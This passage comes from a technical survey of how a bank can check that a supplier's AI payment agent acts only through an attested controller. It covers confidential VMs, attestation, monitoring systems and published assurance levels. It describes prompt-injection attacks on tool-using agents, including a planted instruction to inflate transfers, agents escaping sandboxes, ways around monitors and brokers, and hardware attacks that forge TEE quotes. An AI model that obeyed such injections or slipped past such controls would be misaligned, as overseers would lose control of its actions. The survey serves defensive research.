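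To test the policies, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use tools. For each of five kinds of attack, they used 20 user requests and planted a malicious instruction in the agent's context. The attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time without a policy and never with one. In the attack closest to the invoice case, the planted instruction is to add 1,000 to any amount the agent transfers. The policy requires the user to confirm each transfer, so it stops this attack only if the user notices the wrong amount.

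The policies were much less effective at restoring correct tool calls. With the strongest of three models, 99% of requests led to the correct tool call in normal use, 71.2% with the malicious text, and 81% with both the malicious text and the policy. With the weakest model, the figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time for a typical model request. Per turn, Omega was 5–20% faster than running each agent in its own confidential VM but 36% slower than unprotected containers.

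These results show that well-chosen rules stop the attacks they were written for. They don't show that an agent cannot bypass the policy engine, because the prototype does not yet have the privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues also ran the tests without the measured boot. They estimated from a separate measurement that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, and they assume that a component stays sound once Omega has validated it. A bank relying on the finished design would have to trust AMD, Nvidia, the monitor, the platform and the orchestrator. In the prototype, the last two are Linux and a Python program.

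### Evidence for one pod in a shared confidential VM

A supplier that already runs its controller as a sidecar can move the whole setup into a confidential VM. The VM's quote may then cover only the operating system, because the containers start later. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes dstack-capsule, which gives each pod its own attestation evidence. Several pods share one Intel TDX machine, whereas the usual approach needs a separate VM with about 2 gigabytes of memory for each pod.

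The obvious solution would be to add each pod's measurement to one of TDX's updatable registers. Wang and colleagues decided against it because pods come and go all the time. Every change would alter the register, and a verifier would need the full history of past pods to make sense of the current value. Their system splits the evidence in two:

- *The platform.* The registers cover the operating system and the dstack agent, a service (unrelated to the AI agent) that admits pods and requests quotes. The machine first loads the components that need special privileges, such as the storage and network drivers. It then makes an irreversible switch, which freezes the last register and makes the machine refuse any new pod that asks for such privileges, even after a restart.
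- *The pod.* Each quote has a field for data chosen by the caller. The dstack agent fills it with a hash of the pod's identifiers, the digest of the pod's specification and any data the pod wants to add, such as a nonce and the hash of a decision.

One pod cannot impersonate another, because the dstack agent gets the identity of the calling process from the VM's kernel and uses it to identify the pod. The specification lists the pod's container images, commands and environment variables. If the supplier keeps its 5,000-euro limit in an environment variable, raising the limit changes the digest. The bank can calculate the expected digest itself, as long as the specification identifies each image by its hash and not by a version label that the supplier can reassign.

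The specification also lists the destinations that the pod may contact, and the VM's network software blocks the rest. The quote covers this list, so it provides evidence for mediation. However, the quote identifies only the pod as a whole, not the individual containers inside it. If the agent and its sidecar shared a pod, they would share the evidence and the list, and the agent could contact the bank directly. The supplier would have to put them in separate pods and list only the controller as a destination for the agent's pod. The bank would then check both pods.

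All of this relies on the kernel that the pods share. An agent that took over that kernel could ignore the list and impersonate the controller's pod.

### Agent and controller in separate confidential VMs

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) uses Arm's CCA to split an agent on a phone or similar device into several confidential VMs. The agent's software, its language model and any third-party applications each run in their own VM. Each part's owner checks an attestation token from its VM before sending it anything secret, such as model weights. The VMs check each other's measurements, then exchange data through memory that only they can access.

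Separating the parts added less than 5.15% overhead in every test. On a slow development board, a simple chatbot took 98.25 seconds to answer, compared with 93.45 seconds when the parts ran as ordinary processes. AgenTEE keeps each owner's secrets from the other owners and from the device, but it has no policy on what the agent may do and does not address an agent that misbehaves.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, adds the controller. It is motivated by recent incidents in which agents broke out of containers and virtual machines. The paper argues against putting the agent and controller in one confidential VM, because this protects both from the host but leaves the controller exposed if the agent takes over the VM. The objection applies fully to dstack-capsule and Omega's prototype, where the agent and controller share a kernel. It is weaker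 against Omega's finished design, where a hardware privilege level would separate them.

Airlock runs the agent and the controller in separate confidential VMs. The agent's VM has no network card or disk, only a virtual socket and a virtual file system, both served by the controller's VM. Airlock's threat model allows for an attacker who controls everything in the agent's VM, including its kernel. Even then, any request to the outside world must go through the controller, which checks it and makes the connection itself. The agent also works with fake credentials, which the controller replaces with real ones in requests to approved destinations. If the agent found another way onto the network, it would have no real credentials to use.

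The firmware that manages Arm's confidential VMs enforces this arrangement. It sets up the connection as follows:

1. Each VM submits a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. The policies also state that the agent's VM may share memory with nobody else.
2. The firmware compares the two policies with each other and with the VMs' actual measurements.
3. If everything agrees, it gives both VMs access to a common area of memory, removes any memory that the agent's VM shared with the host and prevents such sharing in future.
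4. It records the accepted policy in a measurement register. Nobody can change the policy after that.

The register appears in the attestation token of the controller's VM, so the bank can learn from one token which software controls the agent, which VM it controls and that this VM's data channels lead only to the controller. Of the designs compared here, Airlock comes closest to letting a remote party verify complete mediation. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that accepts a request only from an agent confined in this way under a known policy.

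Airlock's network policy covers destinations and types of web request, so it can restrict the agent to the payment service but does not compare a payment amount with 5,000. It also does not prevent misuse of a service that the policy permits. The bank would therefore also need the supplier to put the payment rule into the controller's VM.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each with OpenClaw, the open-source agent, first in one confidential VM and then in two. The last column of this table leaves out the time spent waiting for the language model and other remote services:

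| Tasks that mainly use | One VM | Two VMs | Change | Change in local work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 66.7 s | 64.3 s | −4% | +8% |
| Memory and processor | 86.0 s | 95.8 s | +11% | +33% |
| Network | 104.3 s | 114.1 s | +9% | +57% |
| All | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% | +33% |

The disk tasks look faster only because the agent happened to take fewer steps in those runs. The baseline agent already runs in a confidential VM, so the 7% overhead comes from separating the controller and excludes the overhead of using a TEE.

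The hardware is a bigger concern. Abdollahi and colleagues found no commercial processor with CCA, so they tested Airlock's functions on an emulator and its speed on a board that imitates CCA in software. They base their case for its security on an analysis of the design and did not test it with attacks. The bank would have to trust Arm's design, the chip, a modified version of the firmware and a complete Linux system in the controller's VM. Moving the design to Intel or AMD machines would require those companies' cooperation. The agent could also still leak small amounts of information to a colluding host, for instance through timing.

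Airlock's token shows that a particular agent can act only through the controller, but even a perfect enclosure does not rule out the supplier having another agent outside it. A deceptive supplier could keep one agent properly confined and let a second one, on an ordinary server, send payments with its own password. No measurement of the first agent's VM would reveal this, so the bank itself has to guard against it.

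### Protecting only the controller

If the payment service accepts only what the controller sends, the agent can run anywhere, and the bank needs no evidence about the agent. One way to enforce this restriction is to give the payment credential only to the approved controller, and another is for the bank to require the controller's signature on every order.

*Attested key release* replaces the vault described at the sidecar level, which handed out credentials on the word of the supplier's own cluster. A key service now asks for hardware evidence:

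1. The controller starts inside the TEE without any credential and creates a key pair.
2. It requests a quote that covers the public key and a nonce from the key service.
3. The key service checks the quote and compares the measurement with the approved one.
4. If they match, it sends the credential over a connection that only the holder of the private key can read.

The key service in dstack-capsule runs in its own TEE, and both sides have to present a quote before it sends anything. It calculates each pod's storage key from a master key *K*:

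storage key = HKDF(*K*, "workload-storage", machine ‖ workload ‖ specification digest)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. A pod whose specification sets the limit at 50,000 euros has a different digest and so gets a different key. That pod cannot open the approved pod's storage or use a payment credential kept there.

Key release has a major practical advantage because the payment service can keep accepting an ordinary password and does not have to support attestation. But anyone with a copy of the password can use it. If the supplier chose the password and then loaded it into the key service, it could have kept a copy without the bank being able to tell. To protect against a deceptive supplier, the bank has to issue the credential itself and send it directly to the attested controller.

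*An attested signing key* avoids the problem of copies because the secret never exists outside the TEE. The controller creates the key there, and a quote shows the bank which program holds it, as in KNOX. The bank registers the public key for the supplier's account and cancels every other credential for automated payments. It then executes an order only if the signature covers the amount, the payee and a number not used in an earlier order. If an agent sends an order for 48,000 euros with an old password, the bank refuses it, and it also refuses orders from the supplier's second agent.

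This answers the bank's fourth question for its own payment service. The agent may have other ways to send a message to the bank, but none of them moves money. The bank does not have to rely on anyone else's assurance of this, because it operates the service that refuses the requests. However, it has to build signature and quote checks into its systems, and these do not protect an account at another bank that still accepts a password. They also do not prevent actions that need no cooperating recipient, such as deleting the supplier's own files.

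He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a system of this kind for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, for example by changing a firewall. The agent has no credentials for making changes. It proposes a change to a separate approval service, which issues a signed certificate for that exact operation. The broker then checks that:

- the signature is genuine and the certificate is still valid,
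- the request matches the certificate,
- nobody has revoked the approval or changed the policy since,
- the infrastructure is still in the state on which the approval relied, and
- nobody has used the certificate before.

If all this holds, the broker obtains a temporary credential limited to the operation, makes the change and signs a record of the outcome. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on AWS, the minimum AWS allows.

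He and Yu prove that an agent cannot change anything without a valid, matching certificate. To rule out bypassing the broker, the proof assumes that the agent has no credential of its own and that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker, so a direct request fails. The proof holds only if the deployment's settings make both assumptions true. On AWS, these settings include organization-wide rules that deny risky changes to everyone except the broker. On Kubernetes, they include separate accounts for agents and a check on every protected change.

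He and Yu tested the broker more than those settings. They ran nine kinds of faulty request or failure, 1,000 times each, including reused certificates and requests that did not match. The broker rejected every one. None of the nine had an agent contact the infrastructure directly with a leftover credential, the case that matters most for mediation. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 on AWS, mostly to check the current state and obtain the credential.

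A TEE is optional in this design. He and Yu assume that the broker runs in a secure environment, such as a Nitro enclave or a restricted private network, and report no attestation in their tests. Attesting the broker would not be enough for an outsider anyway, because the supplier administers its own cloud account and could restore an old credential or relax a rule. The broker protects a company from its own agents but does not cover emergency accounts for human staff. For a bank, the same idea works better on the bank's own payment service, where the supplier cannot change the rules.

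### Tying the evidence to the live connection

In step 2 of the key release, the quote has to cover the controller's public key as well as the nonce. The nonce shows that a genuine controller has just produced the quote, but not that this controller is at the other end of the connection. A supplier could run the approved controller on one machine and use a second machine to connect to the key service and pass along the first machine's quotes. Every check on the quote would succeed, and the credential would go to the second machine.

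Omega's platform attestation closes this gap with a hardware-signed report that also contains the user's nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's report and a hash of the public key that the platform created for this connection. The user encrypts later requests with a secret derived from that key. Only the software inside the confidential VM has the matching private key, so a machine in the middle could forward the report but could not read the requests. The hash of the graphics processor's report stops anyone from combining a genuine report on the VM with a report on a different graphics processor.

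Bodea and colleagues checked this protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol by an adversary who can read, alter and drop any message on the network. Leaving out the times of the events, they proved that

AttU(*U*, *c*, *s*) ⇒ AttG(*c*, *s*) ∧ ¬K(*s*)

In words, if user *U* accepts the secret *s* for a connection to a platform with configuration *c*, then a genuine platform with that configuration set up the same secret, and the adversary does not know it. A similar statement was proved about the final answer, namely that a genuine platform computed it for this request with the right application, model and policy.

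The proof covers the messages but not the code, so it would still hold if the policy engine contained a mistake or the agent could escape its sandbox. It assumes that AMD's and Nvidia's attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to its registry. It also models the platform attestation and the agent's execution separately.

The binding is essential when the bank sends a secret over the connection, such as a credential, or relies on an unsigned reply like "this order is allowed". But if every order carries a signature from the attested key, it doesn't matter which machine delivers it, because the signature covers the order itself.

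### How numbering reveals missing records

Hash chains expose changes to old records, but a supplier can still cut off the end of a chain or never write a record. Airlock addresses both problems with a ledger that runs in the controller's VM. The ledger numbers and chains its records, groups them by short time periods and sends each group to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Each entry gives the range of record numbers it covers, so a missing group leaves a gap.

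The ledger also writes a record every ten seconds when nothing is happening. An auditor who finds only these records knows the agent was idle. If even these records stop, the ledger has stopped, and the auditor knows when the gap begins.

Airlock's controller opens a new encrypted web connection only after Microsoft's service has confirmed its entry in the record. This adds 259 milliseconds per connection, or 3.8 seconds over a typical task with about 15 connections. File operations, unencrypted web requests and address look-ups proceed without this confirmation, so an attacker who took over the controller's VM could hide the last few seconds of them. Records made after the takeover have no value, but earlier ones survive.

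Anyone with the ledger's key could add entries, so the ledger has to show which software wrote them. Its first record is the attestation token of the controller's VM. The token contains hashes of the ledger key's certificate and of an identifier for the current boot. If someone copied the token to the start of a forged chain, either their key or their boot identifier would not match these hashes.

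The ledger records that the agent connected to the bank, but not what it sent. Ten payments over one open connection could leave a single connection record, so the bank still needs a signed receipt for each payment. It can also have the controller number them, keeping a separate count for each bank. If the bank then receives orders 17 and 19, it knows to ask about 18. The controller's signed record of number 18 would show whether the order was refused or the message was lost.

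This works only if the supplier cannot roll the count back by restoring an older copy of the controller's storage. Omega adds a value from a trusted counter to every entry in the agents' stored memory so that it can detect an old copy. Abdollahi and colleagues have prototyped a similar defence for Airlock, using an encrypted file system called ShieldFS. Whenever ShieldFS saves data, it waits for an outside register to confirm a fingerprint of the new state. When it next opens the disk, it checks the disk's state against that fingerprint.

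A crash can also leave the record incomplete if the controller sends an order and stops before recording the result. The broker described by He and Yu marks a certificate as used before acting, and attaches an identifier that lets the cloud service recognize a repeated request. After a restart, the broker asks the service whether the change went through. He and Yu simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 that came before the request, the service changed nothing and the agent had to apply for a new certificate. In the other 25, the broker always recovered the outcome and never made the same change twice. If a service offers no such look-up, the broker treats the certificate as used, so an invoice would be paid late rather than twice.

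## What a valid hardware attestation can still get wrong

Even if the supplier's controller runs in a TEE and the payment service accepts orders from nothing else, the bank can check every attestation quote correctly and still pay an invoice it should have refused. Someone may have compromised the hardware that signs the quotes, the approved controller may contain a mistake, or its rules may allow a harmful payment.

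### When the hardware fails

A TEE keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor and relies on encryption to protect it. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit between a memory module and its slot. The interposer for the first, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. The second-hand parts for the second, WireTap, cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The third, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer type of server memory, also for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

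Two attacks from 2026 need no physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of SEV-SNP machines and forge their attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) presents BadFuse, which extracts the secret an AMD processor uses to derive its attestation keys.

| Attack | Platforms | Assumption that failed | What the attacker needs |
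|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | A protected address always leads to the same memory | Access to the motherboard |
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 memory | Encrypted data reveals nothing useful | Access to the server |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Encrypted data reveals nothing useful | Access to the server and control of its kernel |
| Fabricked | SEV-SNP | The host cannot misdirect memory traffic while the machine starts | Control of the host's software |
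| BadFuse | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | The processor keeps its root secret | Control of the host's software and firmware |

All three memory attacks exploit the deterministic encryption in server TEEs, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes. Intel's older SGX for PCs did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger method on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

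Each of these attacks could harm a controller. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography library inside a confidential VM. A controller that signs its receipts with an attested key could lose that key in the same way, even if the attacker never obtained the processor's own keys. Battering RAM can also replay old memory contents (The Hacker News, 2025), so a supplier might be able to use it to roll back a running total.

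### How the vendors replied

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can repair the encryption. CyberInsider reports that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all acknowledged the findings. The findings matter to Nvidia's customers because Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running graphics workloads with no protection, by subverting the TDX evidence for the machine around the graphics processor.

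The vendors never promised protection against someone with physical access to the machine, so their position is consistent. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the attacks confirm the case for excluding physical access from the threat model. That exclusion is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, but not for one in a supplier's basement.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a different physical attack, on the security processor that signs the attestation reports. AMD said the attack was outside its threat model but still released firmware mitigations in December 2025.

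### Why one stolen key affects every verifier

Intel certifies a key for each machine, and that key certifies the keys that sign quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the machine's key from a fully updated server, which let them create their own signing keys and put anything they liked in a quote. One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs.

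With just one such server, a deceptive supplier can write the approved controller's measurement into a quote and add the bank's nonce and the hash of an approval for any order, without ever running the controller. The quote then gives the bank no more assurance than a receipt that the supplier signs in software.

The damage also affects people who have never dealt with this supplier. A verifier checks that the signature leads back to Intel, so every bank that relies on SGX or TDX would accept the forged quotes, however well its own suppliers guard their machines. A key service that releases a payment credential in return for a quote would give the credential to the thief. The WireTap team showed this on the test network of Secret, a blockchain whose machines share a secret seed. They joined with a forged attestation and received the seed.

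A bank that has already registered an honest supplier's attested signing key is less exposed, because the thief would still have to persuade the bank to register a new key for that supplier.

### What updates and revocation can restore

Firmware updates work when the flaw is in the firmware. AMD ties its attestation keys to the firmware version, so that a key stolen from an old version cannot sign for a newer one. In simplified form, the scheme that Shen and Qin describe is:

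- *S*₂₅₅ = the root secret
- *S*ᵥ = H(*S*ᵥ₊₁)

Firmware of version *v* gets only the secret *S*ᵥ. It can hash *S*ᵥ to compute the secrets of older versions, but it cannot reverse the hash to compute those of newer ones. If someone steals the secret for version 7, the supplier installs version 8 and the bank refuses anything older. Security bulletins such as one from AMD (2026) list the version values for each fix.

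BadFuse gets around this by extracting the root secret *S*₂₅₅, from which an attacker can calculate the key for any version, so an update does not restore trust in that processor. AMD told Shen and Qin that its internal expert saw no need for action, because BadFuse depends on a second attack that exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD designed the versioned keys so that flaws in old firmware would stop mattering after an update, and BadFuse shows that those flaws still matter on these processors. A cautious bank might refuse all Milan-generation processors.

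A vendor can use its certificate to trace a stolen key to the chip it came from and then revoke that certificate, but this removes only one machine at a time. Someone also has to notice the theft first, and a thief who uses the key sparingly may never be detected. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) adds that a vendor may take time to act on a report. The vendor could revoke the certificates of every processor vulnerable to TEE.fail, but that would also cut off honest owners.

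### Knowing where the machine is

Since the memory attacks need physical access, a bank can protect itself by accepting only machines in places it trusts. An ordinary quote shows what code is running but not where. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, adds the missing information:

1. An organization that owns machines, such as a cloud company, reads each processor's unique identifier from data that the chip's vendor has certified. It signs a certificate for that identifier.
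2. The bank checks a quote in the normal way and finds the identifier in the quote or in the vendor's certificates.
3. The bank accepts the machine only if the owner's certificate has the same identifier and the owner has not revoked it.

A key stolen from the server in the basement still carries that server's identifier, so a quote forged with it fails in step 3. The owner can also revoke a machine without waiting for the vendor. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on SGX and TDX.

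Sakurai compares this design with four others:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that owns machines | Still a prototype |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Any organization that owns machines | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud companies registered with AMD | Covers only SEV-SNP |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, with the help of a TPM | A TPM quote takes 300–550 ms, and TPMs have flaws of their own |
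| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations | Members have to verify each machine and vote on it |

In each case the bank has to decide whose certification to accept. If it accepted the supplier's own certificates, the supplier could certify the server in its basement. According to the forum post, AWS and Azure sign evidence that a machine is theirs, but Google did not yet do so for TDX or SEV-SNP. The post's author could run Google's published firmware on a private server and get evidence that looked the same as Google's.

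Checking a machine's location does not protect against BadFuse if the owner has certified that machine, because the stolen secret would come with an approved identifier. The bank then depends on the cloud company's honesty and the security of its host software, although a TEE is supposed to remove the need to trust either.

### Faults in the approved code

Even with sound hardware, a quote only identifies the controller, and the hash doesn't reveal whether the program has a fault. Suppose the controller compares the amount with 5,000 but ignores the currency. It would then allow an order for 4,800 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth more than twice the limit. Or suppose an order contains two amount fields, and the controller reads the first while the bank's system reads the second. In both cases the measurement matches the reference value, because the auditor approved the faulty program. If the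 policy relies on a language model, the model's mistakes are a further source of error, as they were in the guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested.

Once somebody finds the fault, the measurement at least shows the bank which suppliers still run that version.

Sometimes the measurement does not cover all the code. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs for the machine's kernel to run. Shen and Qin cite an attack called BadAML, in which a malicious host uses the tables to insert code into the kernel of a confidential VM. The controller's hash stays correct even though the kernel beneath it is running unapproved code. TDX firmware can measure these tables, but according to the forum post, Google publishes no signed reference values for them, so a verifier has nothing to compare the measurements against.

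The same post points out that Google signs the measurements of its start-up firmware but publishes neither the source code nor a way to reproduce the build. A bank can therefore confirm that the firmware is Google's, but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does.

### A harmful payment that the rules allow

Suppose a fraudster sends the supplier an invoice for 4,800 euros, for goods that nobody delivered, and the agent submits it for payment. The hardware works and the controller has no faults. Because the amount is below 5,000 euros, the controller allows the order and signs an accurate record of having done so, and the bank pays the fraudster.

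A lower limit would not solve this, because the fraudster could send a smaller invoice. The controller needs information that is not in the payment order. Two proposals from 2026 would supply it, one by comparing the agent's behaviour with the job it is supposed to do, and the other by having independent parties confirm the facts behind each action.

### Comparing behaviour with the job

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for AI agents on shared scientific computing clusters. It addresses the case where an attacker has hijacked an agent that still has its user's full permissions. Each job gets a signed profile that limits the agent's file and data access, network connections, tools, running time and memory, and the movement of data between projects. A user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model draft it from a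 description of the task.

A monitor in each machine's kernel records what the agent does and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the report with the profile and looks for suspicious patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to shared files, pauses it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

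Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks. In three, the malicious instructions came from a shared data file, a temporary folder that several users could write to, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected all four in each of three trials, after a median of about half a second. That delay mostly reflects the reporting interval, because each attack began about halfway through it. The median amount of data that left the system before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes. On recordings of the same attacks, network data-loss prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two, and a tool that analysed each agent separately caught none.

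The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. The kernel monitor slowed nonstop file reading by 28%, although few real jobs do nothing but read files.

The test was small, and Li and colleagues wrote the attacks as well as the defence. In a simulation without the optional list of known injection phrases, AEGIS missed the compromised tool. A profile that restricted only file paths caught nothing. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but with so few actions, the true rate could still be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level, even if they were typical of normal work.

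AEGIS would detect the supplier's agent reading payroll files or contacting an unknown server. It would probably not detect the fraudulent invoice, because the agent's job is to read invoices and send orders to the bank. It also reacts only after a violation has begun, and a payment can be sent within half a second.

Li and colleagues use "attestation" to mean a signed report on behaviour, and the signing key is not in special hardware. Anyone relying on the report has to trust the kernel, the monitor, the verifier, the job scheduler and whoever wrote the profile. A research centre that runs all of these can do so, but a bank would be trusting the supplier again unless the supplier also ran the monitoring inside a TEE.

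### Independent evidence for each action

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way institutions treat doctors and financial officers. They don't supervise the person's reasoning, but they demand evidence from independent sources before a serious act. A prescription for a controlled drug, for example, requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence. Applied to the invoice, the proposal works as follows:

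1. The agent, which cannot make payments itself, tells a "hub" that it wants to pay the invoice. The hub returns a random identifier for this action and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks each source to confirm one fact. The warehouse might confirm the delivery, and the payee's bank might confirm who owns the account. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
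3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifiers and the expiry times, and makes sure that nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed policy, which refuses anything it does not expressly permit.
4. If the policy permits the payment, the hub makes it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

The policy for step 3 could look like this in Cedar, the policy language that Salfeld-Nebgen uses:

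```
permit(principal, action == Action::"pay_invoice", resource)
when {
  context.amount <= 5000 &&
  context.goods_received == true &&
  context.account_matches_payee == true
};
```

The agent carries the evidence but cannot forge it, because it has none of the signing keys. The fraudulent invoice fails when the warehouse finds no delivery. The identifier also links an accountant's signature to a particular decision, which Farley's receipts did not do.

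The identifier alone may not be enough. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, a testing service signs a statement that the tests passed, but the signed data does not name the version tested. If the warehouse did the same, a hijacked agent could ask about a genuine delivery and attach the answer to the fraudulent invoice. The warehouse's statement should include the invoice number, the payee and the amount. The bank could then check the signed statement against its own payment order without trusting the supplier's hardware for that fact. It would still need an attested controller for rules that depend on the supplier's private records.

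Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but no measurements, so it is unclear how much delay the extra requests cause or how often they would hold up a legitimate payment. He expects the overhead to be easier to justify for high-stakes actions than for routine ones, and a 4,800-euro invoice may fall in between.

The hub can verify that the warehouse signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. An employee working with the fraudster, or a thief who has the warehouse's key, could confirm a delivery that never happened. The warehouse's signature is also weak evidence if the supplier controls the key. Facts can change between the check and the payment, so the signed statement needs a short expiry time. The hub also applies its policy only to actions that someone has classified as risky, so an agent can still pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each permitted.

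## Published level schemes and how a relying party can use them

A bank with thousands of business customers cannot study each customer's controller in this much detail. It needs a short way to state what evidence it requires, such as a numbered level. Four published schemes offer grades that a bank might use, but each grades something different.

### Grading where the key is

Ganesan proposes an "agent authenticator", a separate program that holds an agent's keys and signs its requests to outside services. It also acts as a controller. A person signs a mandate in advance that lists the services and actions open to the agent, and the authenticator refuses to sign anything else. Each signature comes with an assurance level:

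- AL0: the key is in ordinary software.
- AL1: the key is in the operating system's keystore without hardware isolation, or the program has only a cloud workload identity.
- AL2: the key is in dedicated hardware, such as a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave, but nothing isolates the software on the host.
- AL3: the key is in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, and the hardware has measured the software that runs the agent.

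A service can write its policy in terms of these levels. Ganesan's example is "publishing requires AL2 and human approval". The service doesn't have to understand every manufacturer's evidence format, because a verifier has already converted the evidence into a level. Sending only the level also gives some privacy, since full hardware evidence can let several services recognize the same machine.

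The conversion discards information that the bank may need. AL3 covers SEV-SNP, TDX, Nitro and Arm CCA, so a bank that learns only "AL3" cannot refuse the AMD processors affected by BadFuse. It also cannot tell whether it is trusting a chip maker or AWS.

With AL2, as with a TPM quote, the hardware usually does not show which program asked for a signature. Ganesan's authenticator checks this in software, but an administrator can defeat the check. AL2 therefore stops a thief from copying the key but does little against a deceptive supplier.

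If a service accepts only ordinary access tokens, Ganesan's design records the action at AL1 at most, however good the hardware is. The rule is sensible and would also apply to a bank that still accepts a password from an attested controller. Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the authenticator, so nobody has tested the levels in use.

*InterSAGE* has three tiers, which differ only in where the agent's private key is stored. A trusted program holds the key and signs for the agent, which never has access to it. The key is stored in a protected file in tier 1, the operating system's keychain in tier 2 and a trusted execution environment in tier 3. The paper suggests tier 1 for testing, tier 2 for normal use and tier 3 for high-assurance systems. It presents a concept and leaves benchmarks to later publications.

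The two scales do not match. *InterSAGE* labels keychains "HW-backed", while Ganesan puts a keystore without hardware isolation in AL1. Keychains differ in how much they use security hardware, so a tier 2 key could be at AL1 or AL2.

Tier 3 also has a gap that matters more to the bank. It requires the key to be kept in a TEE but doesn't require the policy check to run there. A supplier could run a controller with a 50,000-euro limit on an ordinary server and have the TEE sign whatever that controller sends. The key would never leave the TEE, but the receipts could still cite the 5,000-euro policy.

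### Grading who signs and who assesses

OVERT's *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026) is a standard for records showing that an AI system's controls actually ran. Glacis, a company that sells such controls, wrote the first draft. Glacis' *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* describes four attestation assurance levels (AALs):

| Level | Controls | Records | Independence from the operator |
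|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Declared | None required | None |
| AAL-2 | Running | Optional | None |
| AAL-3 | Running | Signed and chained | None: the operator controls the notary |
| AAL-4 | Running | Signed and chained | Independent notary and assessor |

In the invoice case, the operator is the supplier, and the notary is the service that attests to the records. Signed, hash-chained receipts like Farley's give a supplier roughly AAL-3. Glacis puts its own product at this level because the operator controls the product's only notary.

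Descriptions of AAL-4 conflict. Braidwood, the chief executive of Glacis, called this level "hardware-rooted" when announcing the standard in *We Couldn't Ship Our Own AI* (2026). The company's later documentation defines it by independence and lists no hardware requirement. OVERT's published design principles fit the later definition, since they require the attesting party to be structurally independent of the party it attests to and do not mention hardware. They also state that self-attestation is not compliant, which is hard to reconcile with AAL-1, a level that consists only of self-attestation. A bank should therefore ask a supplier that claims AAL-4 who its notary and assessor are, and ask separately about its hardware.

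Under the later definition, a software-only controller can reach AAL-4. The notary, like the witnesses to a public log, cannot see which policy the controller applied, and the supplier could raise the limit after the assessment.

The sample receipt in Glacis' *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026) would not expose this. It has signatures from the operator and a witness, and a hash of a program, but no hardware quote to show where that hash came from. The assurance level leaves out where the controller ran, so Glacis' *AI attestation, explained* goes too far in claiming that a relying party can tell from the level exactly how much to trust a receipt.

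### Grading what a verifier found

Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, take a different approach. Their scheme, AR4SI, is a draft from the IETF working group on remote attestation. A verifier reports up to eight separate findings about a machine, each as a number from −128 to 127. The standard values fall into four tiers: "none" (no usable finding), "affirming" (2–31), "warning" (32–95) and "contraindicated" (96–127). Six of the findings bear directly on the controller:

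| Finding | Affirming | Warning | What it could cover in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hardware` | Genuine and supported | Genuine, but with known security flaws | The processor and its firmware |
| `executables` | Only approved programs loaded | Unrecognized programs in memory | The controller's code |
| `configuration` | Approved, or no known vulnerabilities | Known vulnerabilities | The controller's settings |
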